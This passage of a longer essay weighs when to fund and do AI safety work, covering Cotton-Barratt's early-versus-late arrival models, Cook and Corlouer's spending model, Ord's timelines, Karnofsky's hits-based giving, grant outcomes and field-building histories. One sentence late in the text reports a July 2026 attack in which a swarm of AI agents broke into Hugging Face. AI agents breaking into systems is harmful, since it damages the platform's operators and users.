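Here *p* is the probability that AI arrives in that period. The factor *n* measures how useful work done now is compared with work done when AI is nearly there, so it represents nearsightedness. The total effort that people will have devoted to the problem by the time they need a solution is *r*. The comparison between the periods is then

early / late = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

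Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios. Their median for relative likelihood was 0.22, which means they thought early arrival a little over a fifth as likely as late arrival. The median for foresight was 1.5, because people can see somewhat better what an early AI will require. For scarcity of effort it was 10, because late AI leaves decades for others to join in. Multiplying them gives

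0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was thus about three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival, even though late arrival was more than four times as likely. Only people already working could prepare for AI in 2025, whereas many people would have a chance to prepare for AI in 2060. Even a small chance of early arrival can therefore justify immediate direct work. If the other two medians are right, work aimed at early arrival is worth more whenever early arrival is more than a fifteenth as likely as late arrival, which means that more than about 6% of the probability over the 70 years falls in the first 20. Someone who shared Ng's forecast that AI was centuries away would put that share lower and could still prefer to wait.

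The model also affects what to work on. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for early AI might make assumptions about what it will be like, so that they at least solve some of the possible cases. Critics who argued that the architecture of future AI was unknown thought such assumptions led to wasted work. If time is short, guessing the design and sometimes being right may be better than looking for a general theory and not finishing it.

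Cotton-Barratt recognised that working on scenarios where AI arrives soon is a lot to ask of a person. Someone may reasonably think that AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, but in most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back with better understanding and think the chance was practically zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a mistake afterwards. He thought this fear of looking silly might keep too many people from working on the early scenarios.

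So far the model assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work others do later, whereas growth was one of Ord's main reasons for starting early. Cotton-Barratt therefore made a growth model with the opposite assumption. In this model effort grows exponentially, and all work attracts more work, so someone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success to a large total as to a small one, and the deadline no longer matters. One unit of work raises the total so far, *h*, by a fraction 1/*h*, which gives

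early / late = p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early)

The researchers' median for the last ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so when only growth counts, work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results.

### How far the inputs move the answer

The inputs came from a handful of colleagues at one institute. Eight of them estimated the relative likelihood after a discussion, so their answers were not independent, and five estimated each of the other ratios without one. The table shows what happens to the direct-work result of 3.3 when one input takes its lowest or highest reported value and the other two stay at their medians:

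| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Result at lowest | Result at highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.55 | 25.5 |
| Relative foresight | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Relative scarcity of effort | 1.4 | 10 | 30 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

Of the three inputs, only the scarcity estimate can reverse the result by itself. If all three take their lowest values, the result is 0.12, so work aimed at late arrival is about eight times as valuable. If all three take their highest values, work aimed at early arrival is 153 times as valuable. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Possibly no one held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt wrote that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the recommendation. It was also unlikely that anyone who had chosen to work at an institute concerned with existential risk shared Ng's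 opinions.

Neither kind of work seemed to him several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind would beat a typical opportunity of the other. He thought the models weakly suggested that people should pay more attention to early arrival, but he hesitated to take the outputs at face value.

The estimate of scarcity matters most, so here is a rough check. Suppose early AI arrives after 10 years and late AI after 45, the midpoints of the two periods. If the amount of work done each year never grows, the late problem receives 4.5 times as much in total, and the direct-work result is 1.5, which still slightly favors early work. The median estimate, that the late problem receives 10 times as much work, corresponds to growth of about 4% a year. At 10% a year, it receives 45 times as much and the result is about 15. The field's spending could not keep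 doubling every year, as it roughly had in 2015 and 2016, but 4% looks like a modest guess.

### Testing the assumptions

The result depends more on how quickly returns diminish. In another essay of the same series, Cotton-Barratt compared the logarithmic rule with the record of various fields. Drug approvals in the United States, for example, have been roughly linear over time while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. But he also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones.

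If success grows with the square root of effort, an extra unit of effort is only √10, or about 3.2, times as valuable when total effort is a tenth as large. The direct-work result then falls from 3.3 to 1.04, and the advantage of preparing for early arrival almost disappears. A modest change in the assumed returns to effort can therefore cancel the recommendation. This doesn't refute it, because Cotton-Barratt was unsure that first-rate contributors are a good measure of progress.

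The logarithmic rule also fails if part of the problem is large and predictable. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with routine work that takes 1,000 units of effort. Any effort smaller than that has no chance of success. Suppose Hanson was right that almost all alignment work is engineering on concrete designs. If AI arrived early and left too little time for that engineering, more theory would hardly improve the odds, no matter how few people were working on theory.

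Cotton-Barratt treated the early and late problems as independent in the growth model, which he admitted was unrealistic. If work aimed at early AI helps with late AI half as much as direct work does, early work is worth 0.66 + 0.5, or 1.16, in that model, compared with 1 for late work. If late work also helps with early AI half as much as direct work does, its value rises to 1.33, which is again higher than that of early work.

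Work aimed at an early arrival of AI probably helps more if AI arrives late than work aimed at a late arrival helps if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, points out that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Outreach to high-school students has little time to have an effect if AI arrives in two years.

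In the same note, Forethought questioned whether the stakes are equal in every scenario, as Cotton-Barratt's models assume. It compared AI that automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If people avoid losing control to AI, Forethought expected the future to be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. A correction of this size would reduce Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5. Forethought also distinguished labour from money, which Cotton-Barratt did not. Experienced researchers can start on the urgent problems at once, but it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, so funders may achieve more by preparing for the mid-2030s.

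That distinction matters for the dispute with Hanson, because Cotton-Barratt compared two ways of using effort today, while Hanson wanted to save it for later. We can adapt the formula to his proposal. A unit of effort that someone saves and spends just before late AI arrives has no nearsightedness penalty, so its *n* is 1. Compared with this, work done now for early arrival is worth

0.22 × n(early) × 10 = 2.2 × n(early)

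Early work beats saving only if present research is at least 45% as useful as research done shortly before an early AI. If it is only a tenth as useful, Ord's rough figure for specific research, saving is more than four times as valuable. Ord's figure is probably too pessimistic here, since he had more distant dangers in mind. But interest on the savings would strengthen Hanson's case for saving, and so would a reliable warning, which would let the saver spend her money in time for an early AI too.

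This calculation suits money much better than labour, which, as Dai told Hanson, cannot be saved up. A researcher has to choose whether to use this year for research, studying or recruiting others, and Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's arguments are more relevant to that choice than Hanson's.

### How quickly a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, took up the question of money directly. They imagined a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. If *M* is the money, *r* the rate of return, and *x* and *y* the yearly spending on research and influence, then

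change in M = rM − x − y

Doubling the spending on research produces only about 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the spending on influence gains even less. Old research also loses 3% of its value each year as methods change, so half of it is gone after about 23 years. This is a milder form of the argument from unknown architecture, in which early work becomes obsolete gradually. The chance that AGI goes well, *Q*, depends on the accumulated research and influence. It follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer program looks for the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

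∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where *p*(*t*) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time *t*, and *d* is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that might make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average annual rate until 2030 was about 30% if AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030, 12% if by 2040, and 10% if by 2050. Even funders with fairly long timelines were therefore spending too slowly. But in all three cases the funder keeps at least 70% of its money invested in an average year, so the model also supports saving much of it.

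Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the first units of work are the most valuable. On an S-shaped curve, they may achieve very little until enough further work has been done, and Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with too little money to reach the steep part soon should save up for it. This gives Hanson an argument for waiting that doesn't depend on interest or better information, although it applies to a small funder who expects little help from others.

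Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if funders received a clear warning shortly before AGI. The overall chance of success rose by 36% when funders could spend a tenth of their money in the last six months. The best schedule also involved spending more before the warning, even though a reliable warning might seem a reason to save. The researchers were not sure why, but suspected that the warning had an effect similar to starting with more money.

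The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* needs around 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Its makers thought its biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that other people would do anyway, which matters most if AGI is far off. The heaviest spending also began after the most likely year for AGI. One reader who commented on the paper found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it discredited the model. This timing follows from an assumption that the funder's capital was growing by 20% a year and that its growth would slow only gradually. For some years after AGI is most likely, the capital grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls, so waiting is the better choice.

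That assumption failed less than three weeks after publication, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Cook and Corlouer had based their growth rate on an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, and more than half of it belonged to Bankman-Fried. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in their model, though they found that it was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending. The collapse also illustrates the risk that savings can disappear before anyone uses them, which neither Hanson's argument nor this model covers in any detail.

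### "Broad Timelines"

Ord returned to the question of timing in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*. He argued that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in either an early or a late date. He forecast when there would be AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He gave an even chance of such AI by 2038, and an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote.

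This forecast would raise one of Cotton-Barratt's inputs, the ratio of the chance of early arrival to the chance of late arrival. His early period ends in 2035, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at about one in five, so the chance by 2035 is between 20% and 50%. Even at 20%, the ratio would be at least 0.29, compared with the 0.22 that the researchers estimated in 2015.

In 2014 Ord justified early technical research almost entirely by its side effects. By 2026 he recommended that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for AI arriving early, because the world would be least ready for it then. He also accepted that direct work has extra value while few people are doing it, and said that this can matter more than the chance that a slower project will finish too late. He rejected waiting for better forecasts because he expected the uncertainty to last until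 the events were happening.

Ord was more worried about the opposite mistake among people already working on AI risk. He thought they might be betting on an early date when they should only be hedging against one, and neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results. He had once decided against writing another book because AI seemed too close. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and if there is a one in five chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On the same forecast, a project that takes twelve years keeps about half. Ord guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

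Ord's later essay also treated nearsightedness more practically. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may build it, under different governments and with methods that nobody uses today. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. He advised people planning for later dates to avoid approaches that depend on present details, and to consider slower work such as training students or founding a research field.

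Ord supported this advice with the example of his own charitable society, Giving What We Can, which started in 2009 and had more than 10,000 members by 2026. He also mentioned AI governance, which in about ten years had gone from an unfamiliar phrase used by one man to a field with hundreds of practitioners. Both are successes that he knew personally, so they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how many such projects fail.

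## Hits-based giving as a reply

Ord's two successes don't show how many slow projects fail. But a funder can accept a high failure rate if the successes are large enough. Karnofsky made this argument in "Hits-based giving", an essay Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, a month before his post on AI. He wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a few enormous successes make up for the failures, as a few start-ups can repay a venture capitalist for many that go bankrupt.

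### The arithmetic

Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value of a grant is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Here it is 500 deaths prevented in both cases, so he considered the grants equally promising. In general, a grant with probability *p* of producing a benefit *V* beats a sure benefit *S* when

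p × V > S, or V > S / p

At a 5% chance of success, the benefit must be more than 20 times that of the sure alternative, which in Karnofsky's example means preventing more than 10,000 deaths. If the funder is too optimistic and the real chance is 1%, the required multiple rises to 100. Only benefits caused by the money count, so if there is an even chance that somebody else would have paid for the same success, the required multiple at 5% rises from 20 to 40.

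A funder who makes many such grants can expect some to succeed. With 20 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. But grants for alignment research were not independent. For example, they all depended on developers eventually using the results, and many depended on AI not changing too much in the meantime. Making more grants gives no protection against a mistaken assumption that would ruin all of them.

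### The historical successes and the rules

Karnofsky cited three cases of donors who took a large risk and had an enormous effect. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, advised by the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded long-term efforts to change the legal profession, though they could not predict whether those efforts would work. Karnofsky chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good.

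Anyone who looks only at successes will miss the similar projects that failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge field, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since he still picked the issues after learning how they had turned out.

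The three cases are also weak evidence about timing. Farmers were already growing wheat when plant breeders set out to improve it, and the breeders could measure every harvest. Researchers could test a contraceptive on volunteers. These donors took risks on solutions to existing problems, while alignment researchers in 2016 wanted to fix faults in machines that nobody had built.

Karnofsky's other main reason was that philanthropists are unusually free to take risks. They don't have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide audience, so they can wait decades for a result and fund many projects that fail.

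He concluded that a funder looking for hits should drop some normally sensible rules. It should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or a case it can fully defend in writing, and it should sometimes side with a minority of experts. An idea with good evidence and wide support has probably found other funders already. He would still take it as a bad sign if no experts agreed.

In place of those rules, Karnofsky proposed looking for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and considering the best and worst that a project could plausibly do. He thought decisions should be made by a few people who know the subject deeply, because a compromise among many is unlikely to be a bold bet. Those people should support strong leaders and attach few conditions, and should know the other funders, who may have had good reasons to turn down a neglected project. He thought funders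 could avoid arrogance by admitting their doubts, studying the objections and never deceiving or coercing anyone.

Under hits-based giving, a funder could support alignment research even though most AI researchers rated it below other problems in their field. Their low rating might mean the subject was neglected. But researchers would also have rated it low if the work was premature, so the funder needed its own reasons to think it wasn't.

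### The bet on AI

In his May post, Karnofsky conceded that work to reduce the risks of a technology so distant and so poorly understood "could easily be futile". He also allowed that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, and that AI laboratories might do everything necessary themselves. He still called the cause "a risk worth taking", linking to the essay on hits, and planned to give more of his senior staff's time to it that year than to any other cause.

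He was more cautious about AI than the essay might suggest. He wanted AI researchers to judge technical proposals, and said Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to bets on a precise forecast. He also worried that publicity about AI risk could do harm by leading to premature regulation or turning AI researchers against the subject.

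### Why tolerance of failure does not settle the timing

Hits-based giving is a good answer to the objection that alignment research will probably fail, because a funder can agree and still pay for the research. Someone who thinks it is too early for the research is instead comparing a bet made now with the same bet made later.

Suppose that $1 million spent on alignment research today has a 5% chance of success, and that the same sum spent in twenty years, when people know more about the design of advanced AI, would have a 10% chance. Success at either date would be worth 40 times as much as some sure alternative. Today's grant easily passes Karnofsky's test, because its expected value is twice that of the alternative. But saving the money for twenty years has an expected value four times that of the alternative, even before interest. A funder who asks only whether a grant beats the sure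 alternative will therefore spend too early.

Waiting is worth less if AI may arrive before the funder spends the money. If *q* is the chance of that, spending now is better when

5% > (1 − q) × 10%

This requires *q* to be above 50%. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, waiting gives a 9% chance of success, nearly twice the chance from spending now. The odds of success are invented, but the example shows that a modest chance of early AI is not enough to justify spending now if research will become much more productive. With a 10% chance of early AI, urgency alone justifies spending now only if waiting would improve the odds of success by less than about a ninth.

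Karnofsky therefore needed a further argument, which he gave in the May post. He thought a philanthropist should regard even a twenty-year deadline as "urgent", because philanthropy often takes a very long time to pay off. In his view, one of the things it does best is support the growth of fields and institutions, which he called "necessarily slow". If a task takes fifteen years however much anyone spends, a funder who starts five years before the deadline cannot finish in time. This answers the too-early argument much better than tolerance of failure does. In the April essay, he had said only that philanthropists are free to support slow work, which is no reason to start it immediately.

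Karnofsky wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years were negligible, but would not have given it such a high priority that year.

The current neglect of the research also supports his case. If many others will be paying for it in twenty years, an additional $1 million will achieve less then, as Cotton-Barratt's model assumes. In the example above, today's grant is the better choice if crowding reduces the value of later money by more than about 44%.

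### Can any failure be excused?

A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can dismiss each failure as one of the nine, which makes a single grant hard to criticise. The results of many grants can still count as evidence. If a funder makes 100 independent grants and puts each one's chance of success at 5%, the chance that all fail should be about 0.6%, so that result would strongly suggest that the funder had exaggerated the odds. With 37 grants, the number the Future of Life Institute made in 2015, the chance that all fail is 15%, and the funder could reasonably ask for more patience.

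Staff at Open Philanthropy also made predictions about their grants, checked them later and published figures on their accuracy. These checks help when the outcome is visible, such as whether a research group has hired the people it wanted, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, made a similar concession in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, writing that the potential of hits-based grants, especially those aimed at global catastrophes, can more than make up for "the lack of learning and adjustment over time". That lack of learning is a serious drawback when the rival proposal is Hanson's, because he wanted to wait so that people could learn.

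### Small chances and huge stakes

Expected-value reasoning can also justify almost any grant if the stakes are high enough. A $1 million grant with a one in 16 million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive has the same expected value as Karnofsky's guaranteed 500 lives. No funder can tell a chance of one in 16 million from one in 16 billion, so anyone with a frightening enough story could make a case for funding. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

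Karnofsky's 10% was nowhere near that small, but it was the chance that transformative AI would arrive, and a grant needs more than that to do any good. His rough impression was that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would bring a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a $1 million grant removes a thousandth of that risk. The chance that the grant saves the world is then

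10% × 5% × 0.1% = 1 in 200,000

On this estimate, the grant is worth 40,000 lives, far more than the sure 500. But the last factor is a guess. A sceptic who thinks early research is a thousand times less effective will value the same grant at 40 lives and prefer the sure alternative. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for alignment research, but the case depends on how much early research can achieve, and large stakes don't help answer that question.

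Open Philanthropy divided its budget among causes, which limited how much it could lose on one doubtful calculation. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in grants for AI risk, out of more than $100 million for all causes. Berger explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review why Coefficient Giving still works this way. If a funder tries to compare animals, people alive today and future generations in a single unit, one of them will usually get all the money. Coefficient Giving instead sets budgets according to how much weight it gives each moral outlook, though this does not show whether the AI grants were worth making.

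### The echo chamber

One of Karnofsky's reservations was that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement might be reinforcing his views on AI. In the April essay, he had deliberately accepted some of this risk. He shared a house with people who had similar interests, and he thought he would miss some of the best ideas if he excluded friends as advisers. As safeguards, he proposed that staff tell the decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

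Outsiders can't easily judge whether these safeguards were enough. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a researcher who said that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy from the opposite side in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that its circle had expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the danger. The same page includes a recollection of a private talk in 2018 in which two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared influencing others, but this also kept outsiders from correcting their view.

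The funder supported some people who disagreed with it. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that its early grantees disagreed about the risks and the remedies. The funder later held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Berger and Oehlsen also note that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have turned to AI safety. Their move into the field counts against the suspicion that only a small group of friends could find the danger plausible, but it does not show that the group chose good grants.

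### Counting the hits

Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, suggested in 2016 that someone should count the successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, he found the approach plausible but worried that a funder who chose badly would in effect be giving at random. The average project might then do less good than the best charities working on global poverty. He also suspected that there had been many more failures than famous successes.

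Comparing Open Philanthropy's own grants with a proven charity would take years or decades, and Wildeford thought the value of reducing existential risk might never be known. He proposed that a researcher instead take the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by everything the foundations had spent. A result about as good as giving cash directly to poor people would largely convince him. He offered $1,500 for the work.

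By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a fee of $2,000 and a more careful plan to compare 40 grants from ten funders, five that took big risks and five that relied on evidence. He and a colleague would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. The project failed that August because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records usually began after 2000.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives a rough count of results for one early AI grant, made in 2015, after the projects had been running for a year and a half. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects would have gone unfunded without its money, though the institute might have kept some of them by giving other projects less. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

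That is a high success rate for a funder that expected most grants to fail, but "fairly well" described progress on the project, which is much easier to achieve than a hit. The 37 projects had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to the wider benefits, because the programme would have gone ahead without it. It had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. That risk is greater when money arrives before a field has agreed on its problems, as the sceptics said had happened with alignment.

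The review of 2016 was more modest. In it, Karnofsky called AI a "very long-time-horizon cause" and did not think he could point to any tangible impact yet. That year's grants included $5.56 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal, about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $500,000 to MIRI. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and MIRI turned from the technical research that had made it prominent to policy. Neither outcome proves that the money was wasted, since both groups' ideas and former staff may have been useful elsewhere.

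### What the funder concluded later

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Karnofsky's early view of AI and the investments in building the field seemed "very prescient in hindsight". But he also wrote that the organisation had been slow to expand its support for technical AI safety, citing difficulty in hiring senior staff and "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending".

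This admission is important because sceptics called technical research premature more often than any other part of the work. Berger expected better returns from then on, since AI systems were becoming capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about risk and try out countermeasures. The funder's experience supports Hanson's earlier argument that research would become more productive once concrete systems existed.

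But Berger also thought that the organisation had spent too slowly, had not noticed quickly enough that the returns were changing, and was "now playing catchup". According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its spending on technical safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Waiting for better conditions only works if the funder recognises them when they come, and this one recognised them late despite nearly ten years' experience of the subject.

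In 2026 Berger was more positive, telling Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". His judgement carries some weight because he had worked on other causes and was at first sceptical of the AI programme, though he was assessing his own organisation. Smith's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the July 2026 attack in which a swarm of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. In the letter, Berger's example is a training programme for safety researchers, now called MATS, which received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by some students. He wrote that many of the most important grantees had looked equally unpromising at the start, which fits Karnofsky's claim that hits are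 hard to predict.

These examples are weaker evidence for starting in 2015. MATS received its first grant two years after the transformer was invented, and Redwood began in 2021, when large language models already existed. A funder who had waited until 2019 could still have supported both. Defenders of the 2015 start would have to show that MATS and Redwood depended on people or ideas that earlier grants had paid for.

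Other funders still use the same reasoning. EA Funds launched a fund for AI projects in 2026 and expected the "occasional home run" to make up for the many grants that achieve little. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a handful of successful grants is enough to show that its programme is worthwhile. One of its successes is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in 2023 and, after a merger, won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A single success can make up for every failure if it is large enough and the failures do no harm. But the $160 million reflects the confidence of another funder that also makes hits-based bets on AI, and does not measure how much safer AI has become.

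Being right about AI is also different from having changed its course. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that events might have gone much the same way without the safety movement. For example, the contributor said, AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Berger told Smith that organisations such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Both could be right, since philanthropy can create an organisation without making much difference to how AI develops.

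Hits-based giving may also have done some harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined its board. The grant may have made a leading laboratory more careful, or it may have helped speed up the race to build advanced AI. An expected-value calculation has to subtract any such harm, which in this case could be as large as the benefit of the best hits.

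## Field-building and option value as replies

A research project that fails can still train researchers. Karnofsky's point that fields grow slowly applies most clearly to this training, because a funder that starts late can pay for more projects but cannot make up for the years people would have spent learning.

### Training people on problems that may not last

The field-building argument has four steps:

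1. Making advanced AI safe will eventually take many people who understand both machine learning and the ways it could go wrong.
2. These people, and the institutions that train them, take a long time to develop.
3. People learn research by working on concrete problems.
4. Early research can therefore pay off through the people it trains, even if later researchers discard all its results.

Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that building a community would be difficult without concrete technical challenges, which is why Open Philanthropy paid for research as well as scholarships. He added that the field would probably grow best if the work was good and plausibly useful in itself. A funder can't ignore the quality of the results, because able students will leave a field that makes no progress.

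Training researchers avoids much of the objection that the architecture of future systems was unknown. A student who studied faulty rewards in video games in 2016 learned to train neural networks, design experiments and notice when a system scores well without doing the intended task. Those skills were still useful when language models arrived. But skills can also become obsolete, and someone trained only in mathematical logic would have had to learn most of machine learning before working on those models.

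In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, compared two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has made a career of thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, professionals have worked on the subject for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second.

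A sceptic can agree that a field needs decades to mature and still favour waiting, because if AI arrives in 2090, a field that starts in 2050 will also have had decades. Dewey's comparison supports an early start only if AI may come early, and he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%.

He described the practical difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Students need professors who can supervise them, professors need interested students, and both need workshops where they can agree on which questions matter. Open Philanthropy tried to supply all three at once by making large grants to academic centres, planning a fellowship for doctoral students and holding a workshop for its grantees. It also wanted to support workshops at the big machine-learning conferences, where the field's researchers publish most of their results.

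Dewey thought this could help even if AI came soon, because doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills. He was much less confident about training people to advise governments and companies on AI strategy. No academic department had people with the right mix of knowledge, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build such a field.

In answer to a question, he also said that a lot of safety research requires AI systems of a certain ability. This is close to Hanson's view that the work needs concrete systems. It weakens the case for field-building less than the case for early results, since students can train while the systems improve, although they have less to practise on in the meantime.

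Dewey described the worst case as one in which the problems turn out easier than expected and the world has a field it didn't quite need. But it would be worse if the field trained people in the wrong methods, provoked the researchers whose help it needs, or taught skills that its graduates used to make AI more powerful.

### How long earlier fields took to grow

Open Philanthropy looked for historical evidence about whether funders can build fields on purpose. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied the history of bioethics fairly thoroughly and the histories of several other fields more quickly. The table gives rough time spans for four of them.

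| Field | Early point | Later point | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | First major institute opens, 1969 | 84% of American medical schools require an ethics course, 1984 | 15 |
| Neoliberal economics | 26 scholars meet to revive economic liberalism, 1938 | Dominant view in the United States and Britain, 1980 | 42 |
| Law and economics | Starts at the University of Chicago, 1940s | Enters the mainstream of academic law, 1980s | about 40 |
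| American environmentalism | Barely a public issue, 1960 | Perhaps 20 million people take part in the first Earth Day, 1970 | 10 |

The spans depend a good deal on the end points chosen. Law and economics, for instance, produced influential scholarship well before most elite law schools opened centres for it.

Muehlhauser mainly concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods of building a field, such as fellowships, professorships and conferences, and that these "often work". In bioethics, $10 million to $20 million of funding over about a decade probably played a major part in transforming the field. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

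Other fields took longer, even with generous funding. The John A. Hartford Foundation decided in the early 1980s to concentrate on geriatrics, which already had journals and professional societies. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser thought American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, although some of its projects disappointed.

Environmentalism is the most encouraging case for someone who wants to wait. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations employed 40 in 1975. Large foundations gave many of the new organisations their first money, but the growth came mostly from public concern. If AI caused similar alarm, a field might grow quickly without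 decades of preparation, though alignment researchers may need more training than lobbyists.

Two other fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, hardly grew. Since the 1960s, cryonics enthusiasts have frozen people in the hope of reviving them, but companies had preserved only about 250 by the time Muehlhauser wrote. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, had attracted little scientific interest since the mid-1980s. Both groups sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of neighbouring sciences, whose researchers then shut them out. Muehlhauser was unsure how much this behaviour mattered, since doubts about whether the technologies could work may explain the slow growth entirely.

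Muehlhauser chose these cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good histories of them existed, so they are not a fair sample of young fields. A field that disappeared after five years is unlikely to have a written history. The cases therefore show that deliberate field-building can succeed, and that success often takes fifteen to forty years, but not how often funders who try it succeed.

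### The year 1000

An AI Impacts interviewer put the field-building argument to Hanson in 2019. Even if AI was far away, she said, people could start a safety field now and gradually add members and knowledge. Some of the problems they studied might also turn out to be parts of later problems.

Hanson asked her to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with today's major problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction, the concentration of capital and manufacturing, and police invasions of privacy. By the same argument, those people should have built a field to study nuclear conflict, which he thought plainly silly. He concluded that people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

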